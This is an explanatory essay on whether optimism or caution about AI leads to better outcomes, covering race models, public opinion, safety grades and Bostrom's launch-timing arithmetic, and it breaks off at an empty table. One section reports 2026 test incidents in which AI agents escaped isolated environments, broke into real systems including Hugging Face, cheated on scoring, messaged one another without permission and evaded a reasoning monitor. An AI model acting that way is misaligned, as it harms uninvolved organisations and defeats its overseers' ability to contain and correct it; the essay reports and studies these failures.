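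Disappointment can also drive funding away from a technology that would eventually have succeeded, and this has happened to AI more than once. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Progress was much slower, and the British government cut its support for most AI research after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with "expert systems," programs that followed rules written by specialists, and collapsed again when the programs proved expensive to maintain. More modest promises might have kept funding steadier, but they might also have attracted less of it at first.

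Optimistic investment can produce useful technology even when progress takes longer than predicted. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would almost end in major American cities by 2025. He was badly wrong, but investors' enthusiasm in that period helped pay for the driverless taxis that now operate in several cities.

By late 2026, investors were asking whether AI spending would pay off. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a November survey by Bank of America in which fund managers who said companies were investing too much in AI outnumbered those who said the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. In the same survey, 52 percent expected at least one of the biggest companies building AI infrastructure to announce spending cuts within six months. Stringham also cites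 a forecast by research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls.

Stringham, whose firm helps companies adopt AI, sees the doubts as a healthy correction. He says press releases and a fear of falling behind drove many budgets, and he advises executives to take a month or two to identify problems AI could solve before they spend more. Hobart and Huber could answer that the fear of falling behind gets ambitious projects funded. The survey can't show who is right, because it records only what fund managers believe. A fall in spending would also not prove that the earlier spending was useless, since many internet companies failed after 2000 but the networks they had paid for remained.

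### Could pessimism lose the AI race?

David Sacks linked optimism about AI to national power at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he called fear of AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried about a "fit of pessimism" arising from an overly regulatory approach. He cited figures published by Stanford University in which 83 percent of people surveyed in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

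The figures came from a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, so they were nearly two years old. A newer poll, reported by the public relations firm Edelman in November 2025, found a gap in the same direction, with 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusting AI compared with 32 percent of Americans. The gap is clearly large, but the questions differ, so the two polls can't show whether it has grown.

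Public optimism does not decide which country leads in AI. The Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public, but American companies still build the most capable systems, and Stanford counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones. Chinese developers have been catching up, and Bove notes that some of their models match or surpass Western ones on particular reasoning tasks. Optimism may have helped them, but so may China's many engineers and its government's support for the industry.

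Other countries in the Ipsos survey fit Sacks's argument even less well. Indonesia and Thailand were almost as optimistic as China, at 80 and 77 percent, but neither builds frontier models. In the Netherlands, 36 percent were optimistic, a smaller share than in the United States, but the country is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Canada, at 40 percent, produced much of the early research behind modern AI. Money, universities and access to computing power seem to matter much more than public opinion.

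Public opinion should have a stronger effect on how many people use AI, since people can refuse to use a product they distrust. The evidence here is mixed. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age people in the United States and 16 percent in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025, although it has less information about Chinese services and may have undercounted their users. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found in 2025 that workers in emerging economies trusted AI more than those in rich countries did and reported using it more at work.

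Even a clear link between optimism and use wouldn't show that optimism came first, because people who use AI and find it helpful may become more optimistic. Chinese respondents have also seen new technology arrive alongside decades of rapidly rising incomes, while many Americans associate recent technology with lost jobs and harmful social media. Some of the gap may come from how opinion is measured, since online surveys in China reach mainly urban, educated people, and respondents there may hesitate to criticize a technology that the government promotes. To show that optimism causes success, researchers would need a change in public mood that had nothing to do with the technology's performance, similar to the rotation of officials that Beaudry and Willems used.

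Sacks can still argue that pessimism slows progress through politics, because frightened voters might elect people who pass restrictive laws even if engineers remain confident. He warned that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" would hold back innovation, but that was roughly the number of bills state legislators had introduced in 2025, and they enacted only a small share. China also complicates the argument. Its public is optimistic about AI, yet its government requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, a rule stricter than most American proposals.

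Data centers are a better example for Sacks, since local opposition can directly reduce the computing power available to AI companies. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, called for a moratorium on their construction in December 2025, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, asked for more limits on them the same month. But residents who oppose a data center often object to its noise and its effect on electricity prices and water, and people who are optimistic about AI could have the same objections.

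## Does optimism make developers careless?

Advocates of caution argue that confidence lowers a developer's estimate of risk, so the developer spends less on safety and an accident becomes more likely. Suppose an accident would cost a company $1 billion and a $50 million safeguard would prevent it. A company that puts the chance of an accident at 10 percent should buy the safeguard, because its expected loss without it is $100 million. A company that puts the chance at 1 percent expects to lose only $10 million, so it won't buy the safeguard. If the true chance is 10 percent, confidence has led the second company to skip a safeguard it should have bought.

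The argument could fail at any step. Confident developers may still measure risk accurately, and worried ones may neglect safety because a rival is close to overtaking them. Some accidents also come from faults that developers would not have found even with more money.

### Optimism about one's own risks

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to enjoy good events and less likely to suffer bad ones. This tendency, called optimism bias, was stronger for misfortunes the students believed they could control. That finding is relevant to engineers, who may feel they control what they build.

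Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that some of the apparent bias comes from how psychologists measure it. If 5 percent of people will develop a disease, the other 95 percent are right to put their own risk below the average. Students' guesses about their future health are also a poor guide to how engineers judge a machine they can test. Weinstein's study makes the first step plausible but can't show how large the effect is in an AI company.

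Even if developers have no general bias toward optimism, the most optimistic ones may be the ones who act. Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten companies independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 65 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few had the money to build frontier systems, so the number of companies that could make this mistake today is much smaller.

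### How NASA got used to warnings

The best-known study of confidence in a technical organization is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen hot gas damage these seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle had returned safely.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the space shuttle's O-ring seals as an acceptable risk. She called this the "normalization of deviance." In her account, NASA's managers followed the rules rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule, and a series of successful flights changed their idea of what was normal.

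The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Working engineers estimated around 1 in 100 flights, while some managers' estimates were as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lowest rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers were much closer, as NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time the program ended in 2011.

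Feynman offered two explanations for the gap. The managers may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers, or they may have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding. Only the first is optimism rather than a response to incentives, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Carelessness without optimism

Competition can reduce safety even when everybody understands the risk. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this with a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.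 The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model measures this as enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself. At 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, and Δ is the leader's advantage over the runner-up, the leader chooses

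*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Neither team underestimates the danger, but with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader took more precautions, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own and overtake. When the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

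Adding optimism to the model makes the outcome worse. If both teams believe the chance of disaster is only 80 percent of its true value, the runner-up is more willing to skimp on safety. With the original lead of 0.3, the leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is at most 0.35, and the true chance of disaster rises from 40 to 65 percent. Optimism and competition can therefore both make developers less careful.

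The model treats the race as a single contest with one winner, but AI companies release new systems every few months and several can prosper at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. If real firms behaved this way, underestimating the risk could keep them in a race that an accurate estimate would end.

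Experimental evidence also suggests that competition encourages carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain this pattern. But players in an experiment risk very little, and people might be more careful if a real catastrophe were possible.

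Racing also gives safety researchers less time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capabilities stay below the level that researchers know how to handle. If a company passes through each level of capability in six months instead of twelve, and its researchers learn at the same rate, they learn half as much at each level. More capable AI could speed up safety research, but it would have to double the researchers' rate of progress to make up for lost time.

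### What went wrong in the tests of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified four patterns in the agents' behavior. The agents cheated to earn higher scores, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. The first is the problem Clark and Amodei described in 2016 with the boat-racing game. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during training and that some of it earned rewards, which may have taught the model to repeat it. The test had 898 tasks, including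 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI also blamed gaps in its safeguards. It had not applied the protections on its public products to these internal tests. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. The company already had a system for monitoring the reasoning its models write out as they work, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

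Staff had also seen warnings. In late May, one team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where people also saw warnings that hadn't yet led to disaster. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the message board was. If so, the company's main failure was not passing on information, a problem Vaughan also found at NASA and called "structural secrecy."

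The independent evidence covers only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the two groups found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This explains the agents' behavior, but the decisions that would show whether managers had been careless came earlier, in May and June.

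Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its Claude models had also broken into real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense. It had also been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. In April, before it knew about the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty.

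Anthropic has since become more critical of its models. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had described the internet as a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no single cause in their training. It also found a fourth incident from January 2026 that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

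Axios noted that Meta reported a similar incident during testing. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from the companies themselves, and METR has called for independent investigators to trace such behavior to particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

These accounts strongly support the last step of the critics' argument, that weaker safety work leads to more accidents. Anthropic also tested that step by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and simulated attacks may differ from real ones, but the comparison isolates the effect of faulty training tasks unusually well.

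The accounts provide much less evidence about whether optimism caused the weak safety work. Neither company named it as a cause, though a company would be unlikely to admit to wishful thinking. Both trusted barriers that turned out to be inadequate, but this kind of overconfidence is compatible with any view of AI's future. Someone who fears extinction from AI can still wrongly assume that an engineer has disconnected a test computer from the internet.

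### Does a company's stance predict its conduct?

If optimism makes developers careless, companies whose leaders stress the risks should behave better than those whose leaders play them down. The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how they test for dangerous abilities and whether they protect whistleblowers.

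| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
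| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The companies at the top and bottom fit the critics' argument. Anthropic, which talks about risk more than most of its rivals, came first. Mistral, a French company whose leaders often play down the dangers of frontier AI, came last. But xAI does not fit, because it received an F even though its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for years and signed the 2023 pause letter. Meta scored twice as high, although its former chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had long dismissed fears of extinction. The Future of Life Institute itself concluded that public statements were an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

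The grades also have weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so they may reward companies that voice the same concerns. The reviewers relied mostly on company disclosures, and the four companies that ignored the survey were among the five lowest scorers. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models for anyone to inspect and modify. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the July incidents.

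Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike's complaint bears directly on the second step of the critics' argument because it concerns spending on safety, but he blamed the company's priorities rather than a mistaken belief that AI was safe.

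Leike moved to Anthropic, where another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. In November, Zvi mentioned in *AI #195* that Coxon had since pledged to donate his equity. The pledge makes a financial motive less likely. Resignations are weak evidence about how companies compare, because employees who are satisfied with their company's safety work have no reason to announce it. But Coxon's departure shows that a company's emphasis on risk does not reassure everyone who works there.

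Anthropic's speed also bears on this question. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI. At about the same time, METR studied his company's internal data and estimated that its models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

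Anthropic invited METR in and gave it unusual access, which counts in the company's favor. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't properly check the report's estimate.

Amodei may be sincere. In the race model, each team could want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. The companies' retreat from earlier pledges fits this explanation. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous, and some of the companies cited what their competitors might do.

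The number of reported accidents is weak evidence of which company is most careful. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, and a company that never searched would have reported none. So far, a company's stance seems related to how much it discloses and how detailed its safety procedures are, but it has not reliably predicted whether the company slows down or avoids accidents.

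### Learning from mistakes and paying for them

Techno-optimists mainly answer the charge of carelessness by arguing that releasing AI early reveals its faults while they are still small, and that companies already have good reason to be careful because failure costs them money.

The events of 2026 give some support to the claim about learning. When Anthropic recreated a similar test, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind its most worrying incident, took seriously harmful actions about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The safety company Gray Swan later measured how often models cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. OpenAI had suffered the most serious known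 incident and seems to have learned from it, though a 25-scenario test can't establish this.

Companies also learned from each other. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, noted that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. His office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested it would have found its own incidents without that disclosure. The episode supports Short's point that reporting failures is valuable.

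The incidents are weaker evidence for early release because they occurred in tests of models with reduced safeguards, not in ordinary use by customers. Some of the models were never meant for the public. Optimists can fairly reply that the testing exposed the faults before they caused much damage. The remaining question, whether future faults will also be small when they first appear, is the one Wildavsky and Jonas disagreed about.

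*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) formalizes the reply about costs. In its model, developers who skip safety precautions save money and may move faster, but nobody adopts their products if they are exposed. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $12 million a round. The careless one moves twice as fast and gets $8 million, while the careful one gets $4 million and spends $1 million of it on safety. If customers discover the carelessness, the careful developer takes the whole market. Carelessness is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 31 percent. A more alert public, or an inspector, could therefore make safety the more profitable choice even if developers' beliefs stayed the same.

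OpenAI's conduct fits this reasoning quite well. It had strong safeguards on its public products but not on its internal tests, which customers never see. The incident also hurt the company, which interrupted some of its training and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. But Hugging Face was harmed too, as were the organizations that Claude attacked, and none of them had agreed to take part in the tests.

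A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the owners' is only $10 billion. They would therefore refuse to pay $50 billion to remove the risk, even though society would benefit. Relative to the damage, the incentive to be careful is weakest for the largest disasters, which advocates of caution fear most.

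### Can safety work backfire?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work itself could make AI more dangerous. They compare it to helping a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk when she is four feet up and someone gives it to her, she will climb higher, and the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has the same form. They assume that a serious failure will happen, and that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so it will involve a more powerful system and do more harm. Suppose the death toll from a failure doubles every year. A first failure that would kill 20,000 people in the second year would kill 320,000 if postponed to the sixth.

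The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. If the chance of failure stays at 10 percent a year, a failure will almost certainly happen eventually. But if researchers halve the chance every year, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that causing damage is much easier than achieving near-perfect safety. They also argue that safety must improve faster than the danger grows. In the example, if the death toll from a failure doubled each year while the risk halved, the expected deaths per year would stay constant.

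Another answer is that people can learn enough from some failures to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the lessons fast enough, and they add that the same reasoning applies to every new attempt. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Companies improved their safeguards within weeks, but Anthropic's newer models still misbehaved in about 30 percent of its simulated tests.

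Different kinds of safety work have different effects. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock for climbers, make a fall less likely and less harmful. A monitor that stops a dangerous test is like a handle. The training method that made ChatGPT follow instructions, which came partly from safety researchers, was more like climbers' chalk because it also helped turn language models into popular products. The argument is a reason to choose safety projects carefully rather than give them up.

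Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't help techno-optimists, because the obvious response to a climber who is bound to fall is to persuade her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will bring disaster closer. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, was preparing a stock offering in late 2026 that could be the largest ever. Its investors may value that reputation, but the company's rapid growth is enough to explain their interest.

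A more familiar worry is that safety measures make people overconfident. Peltzman, the critic of drug regulation, argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, and that the resulting deaths offset the lives the equipment saved. Later research has mostly found a smaller effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more reckless.

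The AI incidents contain hints of the same problem. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it was secure. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation. A company that trusted this monitor might have run riskier tests than one with no monitor.

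Safety workers can reduce this danger by trying to defeat their own safeguards. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have a model try to escape from each test environment before the real test begins. The model is closely supervised during the attempt and has no internet connection. If it gets out, the partner learns that the barrier is weak before anyone relies on it.

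## How much delay is worth how much safety?

Rough arithmetic can test Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder, though this is an illustration, not an estimate from either camp. About 170,000 people die each day, as Bostrom noted in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would prevent every one of these deaths from the day it arrived, the assumption most favorable to Andreessen. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so cutting its risk by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

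Less generous assumptions about AI's benefits lower this threshold. New medicines need trials, factories and doctors, so even a very capable AI would take years to reduce the death rate. If it prevented a tenth of all deaths at first, a year's delay would only have to cut the risk by 0.076 percentage points. This calculation leaves out people not yet born, as well as the poverty and illness that AI might relieve. But it shows that Andreessen's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of people dying alone, because it also depends on how much safer a delay would make AI.

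### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom has warned about human extinction for more than twenty years, so his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to a risky operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she will die anyway, and if it succeeds she will gain many healthy years. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe. The patient may do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon, provided her heart doesn't fail first.

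He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

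(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The condition holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. So a person who cared only about her expected years of life should accept a 90 percent chance of immediate death, because the remaining 10 percent chance of 1,400 years gives her an average of 140 years.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would become (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. The acceptable risk also depends on who receives the treatment. If only one survivor in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the others kept their present 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the highest acceptable risk about 25 percent. Bostrom leaves aside how the benefits of a successful launch would be divided between countries and people.

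### The best time to launch

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. His model has four quantities:

- *m*₀, the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent
- *m*₁, the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400
- *p*₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
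- *r*, the rate at which safety work reduces that chance

The risk after *t* years of waiting is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Waiting lowers the risk at launch, but some people die before they can benefit. Expected life is longest when the wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces delays like these:

| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
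|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest worthwhile delays occur when safety progress is slow or moderate. When progress is very fast, researchers finish most of the work within a year or two. When it is very slow, waiting adds so little safety that people are better off taking the risk while they are still alive, unless the risk is extremely high.

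If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the formula also implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, however high it was to begin with. Waiting another year would then reduce the chance of extinction by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and launching would have saved most of them. The surgery comparison makes this risk easier to justify, but the chance of killing everyone would still be roughly the chance of losing at Russian roulette.

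Bostrom's model uses a yearly risk of death of 2.5 percent, which is too high. It assumes that a person with 40 years left is equally likely to die in each of them, but only about 0.76 percent of people die in a year, because most people are young or middle-aged. The model therefore overstates the number of deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. If the yearly risk of death is 1 percent, which allows for today's population growing older during the wait, the best delay for a 20 percent AI risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to almost 9 years.

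Bostrom finds that if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the same case calls for a delay of 2.6 years, because distant centuries count for less. The delay also grows if people care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. But if the launch would make life much better as well as longer, the delay usually shrinks.

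### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate pace until researchers have a system capable enough to launch. They could then study that system directly, observe it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He imagines that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate again for several years, and then very slow for a long period. If this is right, a month of delay just before launch would make people much safer than a month of delay today.

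In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Bostrom sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some versions, it's even worth speeding up present development so that the period of rapid progress on safety begins sooner. Techno-optimists can cite the advice to speed up, but few of them would welcome the pause.

He also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. The chance that a system fails each test equals its chance of causing extinction. A system with a 95 percent risk will almost certainly fail soon. But one with a 10 percent risk passes three tests in a row 73 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk does so 51 percent of the time, so a few tests can't reliably distinguish them. The planner should therefore decide in advance which results would justify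 a launch, instead of fixing a date. This works only if the people in charge are willing to stop when the results are bad.

The advice depends heavily on the burst of progress that Bostrom expects near the end, for which he offers plausible reasons but no measurements. If a system could hide its intentions from its testers, studying it directly might teach them less than he hopes. A pause just before launch also comes when the system is already dangerous to keep, even in a laboratory. Bostrom acknowledges that other threats, such as new biological weapons, may also make the months around the arrival of such systems more dangerous, and he treats this as a reason to keep the pause short.

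### People the calculation leaves out

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that a civilization spread across the galaxies could support vast numbers of happy people, so every second of delay in reaching that stage loses an enormous number of possible lives. But extinction would lose all of them, and the galaxies will last for billions of years, so he calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. In the arithmetic that began this section, the same reduction justifies a delay of about 16 months.

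The two results differ because they count different people. In 2003 Bostrom mainly took what philosophers call an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills 8 billion people, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objected strongly to this choice. He argued that most people care about future generations, so a calculation that ignores those generations doesn't serve even the people it counts. He also complained that policymakers might act on the conclusion, while Bostrom could disown it by saying he had only explored one point of view.

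Bostrom has replied to such criticism that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be one part of a better theory. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on people who might be born in the distant future. That seems true, but people can care less about later generations and still care whether there are any. Even a modest concern for them changes the result. In the earlier example, where a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's model allows a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect later generations. The risk at launch is then about 6 percent instead of 19.

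Haggstrom's other main objection is that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and this is where the surgery comparison is least convincing. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a launch would impose it on everyone, including people who would rather live out an ordinary lifespan. Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity a launch would be expected to kill. His condition would then permit killing 96 percent of people to give the other 4 percent 1,400 years each, since that raises average life expectancy, but most people would call it mass murder.

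Bostrom discusses how the best timing varies between people, and says that those who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier date because they have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If governments give priority to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best delay becomes shorter. Some people would object that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life and is owed less. Bostrom answers that old age seems undesirable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

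This is a difficulty for advocates of caution, because the people who would die during a delay are disproportionately those with the least power to object. It is a weaker argument for launching early without asking them, because an old person may care more about her grandchildren's survival than about her own chance of rejuvenation. Bostrom replies that grandchildren love their grandparents too, so these concerns roughly cancel, but that is a guess about people's preferences, which surveys could investigate.

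### How much risk is prosperity worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also considers this problem in terms of money in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. He notes that American policy implicitly values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the risk is 1 percent a year, each person's expected loss from another year of AI is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The benefit is 10 percent, so people should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and they should stop immediately.

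As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them and extra money matters less, so at some point they should stop using the AI even if the risk stays at 1 percent. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

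Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for various benefits:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and half as many deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
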